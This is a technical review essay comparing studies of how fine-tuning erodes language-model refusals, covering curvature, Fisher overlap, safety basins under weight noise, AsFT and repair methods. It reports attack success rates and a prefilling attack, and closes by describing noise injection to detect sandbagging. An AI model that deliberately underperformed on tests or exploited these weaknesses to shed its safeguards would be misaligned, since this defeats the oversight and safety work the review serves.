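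*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that weight changes of similar length can have very different effects on a model's broader abilities. To find out what curvature adds to length as a predictor of safety loss, one could divide each Overlap Score by the squared length of the weight change and check whether the result still separates the datasets.

Even a perfect Overlap Score would not confirm the quartic law, because it measures where the weights ended up, not how they got there. Pure Bad trains a model directly to comply with harmful requests, so its gradient very probably points into the sensitive subspace from the start, which would produce a high score through the first-order regime without curvature coupling. The seven datasets would test the coupling only if the researchers also measured each one's initial gradient.

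#### LoRA

The Overlap Score had no clear relation to harmfulness when models were fine-tuned with LoRA. This seriously limits its use as a practical alarm, because many developers fine-tune with LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original model's Fisher information a poor guide to the fine-tuned model. They also suggest that LoRA strengthens curvature coupling, so the score would need second-order information.

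*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, however, reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content regardless of the fine-tuning method, including LoRA. This result makes the first explanation less convincing, although both claims could be true because they concern different measures of geometry. Recomputing F after LoRA fine-tuning would show directly whether the sensitive directions had moved.

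### Forecasting a run

Springer and colleagues write that their approach needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. However, the Overlap Score also needs the final weight change, so it can only assess a run after fine-tuning, not predict its outcome.

Calculating the score partway through a run would give some warning, but the quartic law implies that early readings would be misleadingly low. A fifth of the way through, the predicted damage is 1/625 of its final value. The noise from random projection grows with the squared length of the weight change, so at that point it is about 1/25 of its final value. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 25 times lower than at the end.

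The quantity γ could forecast damage because it depends only on the starting weights, the fine-tuning data and the safety data. Springer and colleagues recommend that developers estimate γ before training, but did not measure it. They say that computing the derivative of the gradient takes too much compute to be practical.

Computing γ requires only the Hessian-vector product Hg, not the full Hessian, and this takes only a few times as much computation as one gradient. A developer could then take the dot product of Hg with the gradient on each safety example, square the results and average them. If low-rank sensitivity holds, the square root of that average is close to ‖F^½PHg‖. With 100 safety examples, the whole calculation would take little more computation than 100 gradients.

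Such an estimate assumes gradient descent with very small steps, whereas optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient and use momentum. It also describes only the curvature at the starting point. But it would still be a forecast, and someone could test it by ranking planned runs by γ and then comparing the ranking with the harm each run caused.

Springer and colleagues also did not measure the exponent of four. They report a single harmfulness score for each finished run, so their results can't distinguish quartic growth from any other kind. They argue that the law explains why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly, since half of the damage in a quartic curve comes in the last 16% of training. But under the t² growth of the first-order regime, half comes in the last 29%, which could also look sudden if measurements are widely spaced.

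Measuring the exponent would not be difficult. A full fine-tuning run in these experiments lasted about 25 updates (100 examples in batches of four), so a researcher could record the safety loss after each one and calculate the factor by which it rises when training time doubles. A factor of 2 would point to a slope in the safety loss, 4 to initial overlap with the sensitive subspace, and 16 to curvature coupling. The harmfulness score is less suitable because a model's answers may not change until the underlying probabilities have shifted a lot.

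*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* proposes a different signal, which researchers can compute during training. It is meant to detect when curvature steers the updates towards directions associated with broad degradation. This could in principle give earlier warning than the Overlap Score, but the signal tracks a model's general abilities, so it might miss a change confined to refusals.

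### Forgetting without conflicting gradients

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* provides more direct evidence that curvature can erase trained behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, on narrow data mixed with different amounts of its original pre-training data, then trained it on pre-training data alone. At each step of this second phase, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a part due to its slope and a part due to its curvature.

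The curvature part mattered more as the share of narrow data in the mixture increased. The loss also became steadily sharper along the direction in which later training moved the weights. As a result, the model could forget what it had learned even when the gradients for the old and new data did not conflict, and a check for opposing gradients alone would have missed this.

The study does not show that the same thing happens to safety. The model forgot a narrow dataset during further training on pre-training data, whereas the safety question is whether a model loses its refusals during a harmless fine-tuning task. The study also measured loss rather than behaviour, so we can't tell from the results how much curvature it takes before a model begins to comply with harmful requests. A developer already knows the proportion of narrow data in a mixture, and that may predict fragility just as well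 as curvature does.

The experiment also measured a different effect from the one in the quartic law. It measured how sharply the loss on the old behaviour curves along each update. The quartic law describes curvature coupling, in which the curvature of the new task's loss redirects later updates. In the two-weight example, all of the damage comes from coupling. By t = 1, y has already moved, so the safety loss has a slope. If training continues for another 0.01, that slope accounts for 0.005 of the next rise in the safety loss, and the safety loss's curvature accounts for only 0.00005.

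The same distinction matters for a result that seems to contradict the Pythia-70M study. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews and then the topics of news articles. In two of the model families, they examined 19 updates that each raised the loss on the old task by more than 0.05. The slope accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them. Curvature added substantially to the rise in the other two, which came from the same step of closely matched runs.

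These results suggest that the slope usually dominates within a single update, but they do not rule out curvature coupling over a whole run. One exception came from a separate experiment by Ruscio and colleagues, in which an update raised the old-task loss by 0.29, although the slope implied a fall of 0.13.

Ruscio and colleagues identified another way for a model to forget without a conflict between current gradients. Adam's updates combine the latest gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. In all 13 runs that they analysed step by step, the latest gradients tended to preserve the probability of the old answers, while the stored gradients reduced it. Clearing the stored gradients partway through training lowered the final loss on the old task in all six Adam comparisons. For Pythia-410M, however, most of that benefit disappeared when they compared models that had learned the new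 task equally well.

The theory of Springer and colleagues idealises training as gradient flow, which does not store past gradients. An estimate of γ made before training would therefore miss any damage that stored gradients cause. Repeating a fine-tuning run with and without momentum, while recording the safety loss at each step, would help to separate the two effects.

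## Is safety stored in a sharp or a flat region, and how does fine-tuning change it?

Low curvature may not be a reliable sign that a model's refusals are robust. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made the safety loss landscape much flatter, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still broke the refusals. Springer and colleagues, by contrast, base their theory on a sharp safety loss, with refusals depending on a few steep directions. Such sharpness would explain how small changes to the weights could destroy refusals.

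### Few directions and little curvature

Guo and colleagues estimated their block-wise empirical Fisher for the Llama model as released, after safety training on about 10,000 refusals, and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. For the control, they tracked a separate copy of the model trained on science questions.

In the released model, the steepest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, counting only the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block. The gap was widest in the second-to-last layer, at 72% against 22%. The number of directions above a fixed threshold differed less, at 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions.

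The hundredfold drop in the largest eigenvalues after safety training is compatible with this concentration, because concentration depends only on the eigenvalues' relative sizes. Eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 are as concentrated as eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1, but they describe a landscape that is a hundred times flatter. Refusals can therefore depend on a few directions, as Springer and colleagues expect, even if none of those directions is steep.

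### The effect of 100 harmless examples

Harmless fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 0% to 59.6% in this safety-trained model, and to 85.7% in the variant trained on only 256 refusals. In a third variant, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate rose from 0% to 67.0%. Fine-tuning that variant on 5,000 examples instead of 100 raised the rate only to 67.9%, so 100 examples were enough to cause most of the damage.

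The curvature on refusals rose mainly in the last layers. The largest eigenvalue for refusals grew by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output back into the model's running state. For science questions, it grew by a factor of 1.2. In the middle layers, the curvature on refusals continued to fall.

Guo and colleagues argue that this re-sharpening explains the collapse better than conflict between the gradients of the new data and those of the safety data. To test the role of conflict, they fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The variant trained on 256 refusals then answered 54.2% of harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. Conflict is therefore not necessary for a collapse, but reducing it prevented about a third of the damage.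 A second method of selecting low-conflict examples gave less consistent results. With those examples, the model trained on 10,000 refusals answered 70.6% of harmful requests, more than the 63.4% it answered after fine-tuning on random ones.

None of these runs changed the curvature while holding everything else fixed, so they can't show that re-sharpening caused the collapse.

### Are the refusals erased or overridden?

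Guo and colleagues think that the damaged model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. They decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see which words it made most likely. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the damaged model restored 97% of the refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the margin negative. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the final layer controls the switch, but the result is almost guaranteed because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer. A model given another model's final state will therefore make nearly the same next-word prediction. The results of copying earlier layers' states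 are more informative. The effect grew with depth, which suggests that late layers matter, but the 97% figure adds little to that evidence.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that doubling the dose of fine-tuning from 50 to 100 shifted the weight changes towards deeper layers in all four models, but the average depth at which its recovery test brought back refusals stayed the same. The layers that change most are therefore not necessarily the ones that determine whether a model refuses, and an alarm that monitors only one layer could miss damage elsewhere.

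The evidence from recovery is stronger. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the variant trained on 256 refusals. *Safety at One Shot* reports full recovery from a single safety example, even after fine-tuning on harmful data. A model could hardly relearn refusals from so little data if fine-tuning had erased everything they depend on.

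But an attack success rate of 0% can also mean that a model refuses everything. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model to refuse 1,000 harmless prompts. Both copies then refused all the harmful requests in a standard test, but one also refused 66.5% of ordinary requests and the other refused 100%. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects using multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which may not reveal this problem.

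### LoRA and ASAM

Guo and colleagues repeated the harmless fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a form of SAM that defines nearby weights relative to each weight's size. They expected both methods to limit re-sharpening. The table gives the attack success rate on HEx-PHI after fine-tuning on Alpaca, with the rate before fine-tuning in brackets.

| Model | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 | ASAM, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 |
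|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released (6.2%) | 75.4% | 2.4% | 63.3% | 71.2% | 44.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama, 256 refusals (0%) | 85.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.8% | 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals (0%) | 59.6% | 11.0% | 42.1% | 67.6% | 31.2% | 49.4% |
| Qwen, as released (7.3%) | 63.6% | 4.5% | 32.7% | 57.9% | 9.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 refusals (0%) | 72.4% | 0.1% | 18.7% | 69.4% | 21.2% | 52.1% |
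| Qwen, 10,000 refusals (0%) | 67.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% | 34.2% |

With 100 examples, LoRA prevented most of the damage. ASAM helped too, much more for Qwen than for Llama. With 5,000 examples, LoRA protected the models less, especially Llama. ASAM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank for Qwen and the released Llama model but hardly changed for the two safety-trained Llama models.

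Guo and colleagues attribute the early protection to lower sharpness in the last layers, but they do not report curvature for the LoRA and ASAM runs. LoRA may have protected refusals just by changing the model less. The Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals scored 63.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its score was 65.3% after LoRA training on 100 examples and 47.2% after full fine-tuning. The methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, and ASAM made twice as many updates as ordinary fine-tuning.

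The runs with 5,000 examples are weaker evidence about safety in particular, because full fine-tuning lowered that Llama model's MMLU score to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model had lost much of its general ability as well as its refusals.

### Why a flat model still broke

Under the second-order approximation, if the curvature is a hundred times lower, the weights have to move ten times as far in the same direction to do the same damage. The safety-trained Llama model, which was flatter, should therefore have been much more robust than the released one. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it did somewhat better, at 59.6% against 75.4%. With Dolly, another public instruction dataset, the two models were closer, at 64.5% against 66.9%. With LoRA, the safety-trained model did worse, at 11.0% against 2.4%.

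Ranking the Llama models by their level of sharpness also puts them in the wrong order. In most middle layers, the damaged model was still flatter than the released model. If the last layer had also flattened a hundredfold during safety training, an 11.2-fold rise would have restored only about a ninth of its original sharpness. An alarm triggered above a set level of sharpness would then have flagged the released model, which answered 6.2% of the harmful requests, before the damaged one, which answered 59.6%.

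Robustness improved only slightly, so the hundredfold drop in the empirical Fisher may mostly reflect a better fit to the training refusals. A better fit would lower the empirical Fisher much more than it would increase the distance the weights can move before refusals fail.

Fit explains the re-sharpening less completely. The last layer sharpened while the middle layers flattened, but if fine-tuning had only made the model less confident in its refusals, the gradients should have grown by roughly the same factor in every layer. Something else must have changed as well.

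A worse fit could still explain part of the difference between 11.2 and 1.2. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, much less than refusals did. Guo and colleagues do not report the loss on either dataset, so the effect of curvature is hard to separate from the effect of fit.

### Which checkpoints would show a warning?

The most serious problem for prediction is timing. Fine-tuning on 100 examples took 25 updates, but Guo and colleagues did not report how the curvature changed between the first update and the last. The invented figures below show two ways the last layer could have sharpened, with curvature given relative to its starting value.

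| Updates completed | Attack success rate | Curvature, if it rises early | Curvature, if it rises with the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 35% | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 60% | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Both versions end at 11.2, but only the early rise would let a developer stop in time. The developer would have to save the model after every update, at least at the start, to tell them apart. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that models forget rapidly at the beginning of fine-tuning and then stay stable, so the first few updates probably matter most, and a checkpoint halfway through could already be too late.

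At each checkpoint, the researcher should measure curvature on harmful prompts that were not in the safety training set, and the loss on the matching refusals. The loss takes less compute to measure and may rise before the model starts to comply, so a rise in curvature is a useful warning only if it comes before the rise in loss or adds information that the loss doesn't provide. The test also needs fine-tuning runs that leave refusals intact, such as LoRA on the released Llama model, to see whether the last layer sharpens in those too.

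Curvature would not have to be measured exactly at every update. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* estimates sharpness by perturbing the weights, and in a 14-million-parameter model this estimate closely followed the largest Hessian eigenvalue throughout pre-training. The same checkpoints could also be used to test activation-based signals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) models refusal as a cone of directions in activation space, and proposes measuring whether harmful prompts still activate those directions and how much of the change from fine-tuning lies along them.

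### A landscape that barely changed

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, first released in November 2025. They found that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content almost unchanged.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they chose two directions in weight space using gradients, moved the weights along both, and recorded the loss at each point of a 20 by 20 grid. They then compared the curvature across the grid before and after fine-tuning:

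structural difference = (1 − |correlation between the two curvature maps|) × 100%

The result was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. In another comparison, with LoRA, the figures were 12.79% and 71.98%. The landscape for harmful content changed less both times, but how much it changed depended heavily on the set-up. Each grid used only 32 text samples and two directions out of billions.

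Bach and colleagues also compared the loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. In the published version, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.85 to 0.995 for harmful content, across three models and two fine-tuning methods, and from −0.47 to 0.86 for general and specialised data. The November 2025 preprint includes two further model families, Mistral and Gemma, where the correlations for harmful content were lower, at 0.77 and 0.80.

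These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, partly because Guo's team measured the loss on refusals and Bach's team measured the loss on harmful text. A model can become much less likely to begin an answer with a refusal without becoming much better at predicting harmful text in general.

The structural difference also does not measure the size of the curvature. If every curvature on the grid rose by a factor of 11.2, the two maps would still correlate perfectly, so the structural difference would be 0%. The metric could miss a change confined to one matrix in the last layer, because the grid moves weights throughout the attention and feed-forward layers.

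Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses safe behaviour without removing it, which agrees with the recovery experiments of Guo and colleagues. But in their own experiments, their measure would not have warned of the rise in harmful responses. LoRA fine-tuning raised Llama's rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%, while its losses on harmful content before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995. For Qwen, the rate rose from 0% to 24.7%, with a correlation of 0.994.

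### Using curvature for repair

Bach and colleagues do make good use of curvature after the failure. Their method raises the loss on harmful content while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning task nearly constant. To find a suitable step, it multiplies the gradient of the harmful-content loss by an approximate inverse of the task loss's Hessian:

Δ = H_task⁻¹ g_harmful

This shortens the step in directions where the task loss curves sharply. Suppose the task loss has curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradient of the harmful-content loss is (1, 1). A full step along that gradient raises the harmful-content loss by 2 and the task loss by 50.5. The corrected step is (0.01, 1), which raises the harmful-content loss by 1.01, about half as much, and the task loss by 0.505, a hundredth as much.

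The researchers approximated the inverse Hessian from changes in the gradient over a series of small steps. They repeated the procedure three times, using 50 harmful examples for the gradient. Each curvature estimate took about seven minutes on one GPU. The table gives the share of harmful requests in AdvBench that each model answered.

| Model and fine-tuning method | Before repair | After repair |
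|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 21.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, full | 42.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, full | 52.0% | 22.5% |

The repair was less complete under attack. When the researchers began each answer with four words that were not a refusal, the repaired Llama-3.1 model complied 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the unrepaired model and 47.4% for the original.

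Following the gradient of the harmful-content loss without the curvature correction left the harmful response rate at 24.5%, so the correction seems to help. However, part of the benefit may come from undoing the fine-tuning, because each repair step also shrinks the LoRA weights slightly, which moves the model back towards the original. In Qwen, the correlation between the repaired and original models' losses on ordinary Dolly examples rose from 0.01 to 0.46 during the repair. Testing the shrinkage alone would show how much it contributes.

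The comparison with other repair methods also shows that the loss on harmful content is a poor measure of safety. One method raised that loss to 44.0 but still had a harmful response rate of 22.0%, while the curvature-based method raised it only to 15.5 and had a rate of 3.0%. Bach and colleagues point out that a model can have a high loss on harmful text because it has become incoherent, without having learned to refuse. This is another reason not to treat a stable landscape for that loss as evidence of stable refusals.

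### Why the starting point is not enough

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same Llama model with LoRA on different datasets and scored their answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The original model scored 1.01. The score rose to 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples and to 4.64 after training on harmful data. The study did not measure curvature, but because every copy started from the same model, no measurement of the original alone could have predicted this difference.

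Another dataset had harmless requests and answers, and a content filter flagged none of its examples, but training on it raised the score to 2.82. The original model tended to refuse these requests. Training on helpful answers to them taught the model to refuse less, including when requests were harmful.

All the copies started from the same weights, so they had the same curvature on refusals. A developer who measured only this curvature would have given every run the same risk score. A forecast also needs information about the new data, such as the fine-tuning gradient or the curvature coupling γ in the quartic law.

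Wang and colleagues found a simpler signal in the data, which is how often the original model refuses the training prompts. Across four datasets with the same answers but differently worded prompts, the model became more harmful after training when its initial refusal rate was higher. But across nine other conditions, the initial refusal rate had almost no relation to later harm, with a rank correlation of 0.10. They suggest that the model sometimes learned to ignore a superficial feature of the prompts instead of changing how readily it refused.

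The weight changes were not easy to tell apart. In one set of attention matrices, the updates from the damaging harmless data and the ordinary data had a cosine of 0.62 with each other, and cosines of 0.30 and 0.29, respectively, with the update from one harmful dataset. If the refusal loss is steep in the directions where the two harmless updates differ, weighting them by the Fisher information of that loss could separate them where plain cosines do not. These matched datasets would test this well, because the answers are the same and the outcomes are very different.

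## What does adding noise to the weights reveal about a model's safety?

Curvature describes the landscape very close to the current weights. To see farther, a researcher can move the weights some distance in a random direction, give the altered model a set of harmful requests, and count how many it answers. The researcher can then repeat this at several distances and plot the counts against distance, without computing any derivatives.

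### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in this way. They drew each direction at random and scaled it so that a distance α of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its size. This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers. At 20 steps along each direction, they gave the model 80 requests from AdvBench and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

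All four models kept refusing harmful requests within some distance of their original weights, then abruptly stopped. Peng and colleagues call this region the safety basin. They found the same shape with a different judge and a different set of harmful requests. The basin was wider in a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model than in the 7-billion-parameter version. Scores on three general-knowledge subjects changed more gradually than refusals did.

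Far from the original weights, the models produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases. But gibberish doesn't fully explain the rise in measured attack success at the edge of the basin. At α = −0.25, Llama-2 answered a request about computer viruses with fluent guidelines, and its text stayed fluent up to a distance of about 0.4.

### The VISAGE score

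To summarise the basin in one number, Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5 where S(α) < 100

S(α) is the attack success rate in percent. The score is an average over three random directions, and a higher score is meant to indicate that a model will stay safer after fine-tuning.

The condition S(α) < 100 has an odd effect because it excludes every point where all the attacks succeed. Suppose one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.1 and another up to 0.4, and both answer everything beyond that. Both score 100, although the second model's basin is four times as wide. If each model refused just one of the 80 requests at every outer point, the scores would fall to 21 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

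The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Llama-3 had no default system prompt, so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama-2's.

| Model | Default system prompt | Llama-2's system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.3 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 64.9 |
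| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 81.6 | 73.6 |

Mistral ranks above Vicuna with the default prompts, but below it when both have the same prompt or none. The ranking therefore partly reflects the prompts, not just the weights.

There is very little evidence that VISAGE predicts what happens after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues scored four models but reported fine-tuning results for only two, Llama-2 and Vicuna. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

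| Harmful training examples | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Llama-2 has the higher VISAGE score and, as predicted, stayed slightly safer after fine-tuning. But with only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time. Ranking the models by their attack success rates before fine-tuning also gives the right order, and doesn't require adding noise to the weights.

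VISAGE is measured on the starting model alone, so it can't reflect differences in the training data. When Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, Llama-2's attack success rate after training was 0.2%, compared with 95.4% after training on the harmful examples alone.

### Why random directions miss the danger

Llama-2 can withstand a lot of random noise in its weights, yet fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of its refusals. A short calculation shows how both can be true.

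Suppose that refusals depend on only d of a model's n dimensions, and let u be a random direction of length 1. We can choose coordinates so that the first d axes span the sensitive subspace. The squares of all n coordinates of u add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/n. The average squared length inside the subspace is therefore

E‖Pu‖² = d/n

where P is the projection onto the subspace. With 100 sensitive dimensions out of 8 billion, this is 0.0000000125, so about 0.00011 of the noise's length lies inside the subspace. Noise of length 250 moves the weights only 0.028 in the directions that matter. A fine-tuning step of length 0.1, at an angle of 60 degrees to the subspace, moves them 0.05. If damage grows with the square of that distance, the fine-tuning step does about three times as much damage as noise 2,500 times as long.

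Trying more random directions hardly helps to find one that overlaps strongly with the subspace. In this example, even the best of a million would typically have less than twice the average overlap. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can move the weights into the subspace because its gradient can point there or, as Springer and colleagues argue, because curvature can bend its path towards it.

Peng and colleagues noted that a random direction would be nearly at right angles to the path of a fine-tuning run, so they plotted the path using the line between the original and fine-tuned weights.

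Adding enough noise to the weights eventually breaks a model, but this may be the combined effect of billions of slightly sensitive directions. We therefore learn little about the few steep directions from how far the noise moves the weights before the model breaks.

### Most-case and worst-case landscapes

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted two landscapes. For the most-case landscape, they moved the weights in a random direction to represent typical changes. For the worst-case landscape, they moved the weights equally far in the most damaging direction they could find by gradient search. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

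The most-case landscapes were basins. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals did not change at all until the typical change to each weight exceeded 0.001, and mathematics and general knowledge held steady up to 0.0015. In the worst-case landscapes, every ability was gone at the shortest distance plotted.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction of further training by Qwen's own developers looked much like a random one. The basin was narrower in the direction of training on Alpaca. In the direction of training on harmful data, refusals collapsed quickly, but the model kept its other abilities.

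These three plots require a finished fine-tuning run, but Chen and colleagues also tried a version that does not. They calculated the gradient on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used to produce emergent misalignment, and moved Qwen's weights in that direction. Refusals failed after a smaller move than in the direction calculated from secure code, while general knowledge survived about equally far in both directions.

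This is a more promising way to forecast a training run than random noise, because a developer can calculate the gradient on the planned data before training. But the comparison covers one model and two datasets. It also tests refusals, and Betley and colleagues' models mostly kept refusing even as they became misaligned in other ways.

#### A guarantee that is too small to use

Chen and colleagues prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning run, even in the worst direction. Let p be the original model's average score under random noise of standard deviation σ. After fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the average score under the same noise is at least

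Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average score depends on a cloud of nearby models. If fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud by much less than σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so their average scores can't differ much.

For Qwen's refusals, p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. The guaranteed refusal rate then falls quickly with distance:

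| Distance the weights move | Guaranteed refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured, on harmful data at a low learning rate, moved the weights by 0.071. Two runs on Alpaca moved them by 0.25 and 3.14. The guarantee is practically zero for all three runs.

By contrast, random noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of about 251 in this model and leaves at least 90% of refusals intact. Chen and colleagues therefore describe common fine-tuning runs as lying inside the basin but outside the guaranteed region. The run on harmful data also lies inside the basin, so a run's being there is little evidence that it is safe.

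A wider basin would extend the guarantee to proportionally larger distances. But guaranteeing even a 50% refusal rate at a distance of 0.071 would require a σ of about 0.055, and Qwen had lost all its coding ability at a σ of 0.006. The guarantee also applies to the fine-tuned model with noise added, while a developer would normally deploy the model without noise.

### Enlarging the basin

Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin during pre-training. For each training example, their GO optimizer adds fresh random noise to the weights, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original weights. They trained one 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model with GO and another with AdamW, a version of Adam, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. The loss on web text like the pre-training data rose by 0.40 in the GO model, from 2.97 to 3.37, and by 0.55 in the AdamW model,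 from 2.94 to 3.49.

They conclude that robustness to noise leads directly to less forgetting, and describe a "strict correspondence" between the two. To test this, they compared GO with other training methods, including SAM and continuous dropout, which multiplies internal signals by random noise. The table gives the rise in loss on web text. The noise changes each weight by about 0.02, and fine-tuning moves the weights a hundredth as far overall as the noise does.

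| Pre-training method | Noise | Fine-tuning on mathematics | Fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.63 | 2.94 | 3.95 |
| SAM, small radius | 0.41 | 3.78 | 4.18 |
| SAM, large radius | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Continuous dropout, weak | 0.19 | 5.98 | 6.65 |
| Continuous dropout, strong | 0.07 | 1.98 | 3.09 |
| GO | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

GO did well on all three tests, but a model that withstands noise better does not always forget less in fine-tuning. The model trained with weak continuous dropout withstood noise better than the AdamW model and both SAM models, yet it forgot the most.

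The table also contradicts the claim that noise sets an upper limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, at least when both move the weights the same distance. In every row, fine-tuning raised the loss more than noise did, although it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. Because these small models had no safety training, the experiment can't show whether a wider basin protects refusals.

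### A basin that is narrow in some directions

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in which a model's weights can safely move. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and called the difference the alignment direction. They then measured how far the weights could move in this direction before safety failed, and compared that distance with the distance in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data.

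| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this a narrow safety basin. Their training method, AsFT, tries to keep the model inside it by penalising the part of each weight change that lies at right angles to the alignment direction:

loss = task loss + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

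Here ΔW is the weight change, C⊥ keeps only its orthogonal part, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One test of AsFT fine-tuned Llama-2 with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 90% were news articles to classify and 10% were harmful. The share of harmful answers was 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% with AsFT, while accuracy on the news task was 84.3% in both cases. Across four models, AsFT reduced the average share of harmful answers from 43.1% to 7.6%. When the data contained no harmful examples, Llama-2's rate was already low after ordinary fine-tuning, at 2.4%, and AsFT reduced it to 1.6%.

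AsFT clearly helps, but the explanation of why it helps is less convincing. Almost every direction in weight space is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, including the random directions in which models can move a long way and still refuse harmful requests. So that angle can't explain why harmful fine-tuning is dangerous.

The penalty may instead work mainly by keeping the total weight change small. Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.0006 between the harmful directions and the alignment direction, so less than a millionth of the squared length of a harmful update lies along the alignment direction. Penalising movement in every other direction is therefore almost the same as penalising the whole update. When they penalised only movement along the alignment direction, harmful answers did not decrease, but such a penalty would have barely constrained the update.

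AsFT applies its projection to whole weight matrices, which may preserve more of the update than this calculation suggests. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on the size of the update would show how much the alignment direction contributes.

### Noise that improves a model's score

Noise can also help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Noise normally lowers a model's score. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that in a sandbagging model, noise might disrupt the underperformance before it damages the model's ability, so the score would rise before it fell.

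They increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using five random seeds. The improvement ratio is the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. It can't fall below 1, and even an honest model's ratio will usually be slightly above 1 by luck, because it uses the best of about 500 results.

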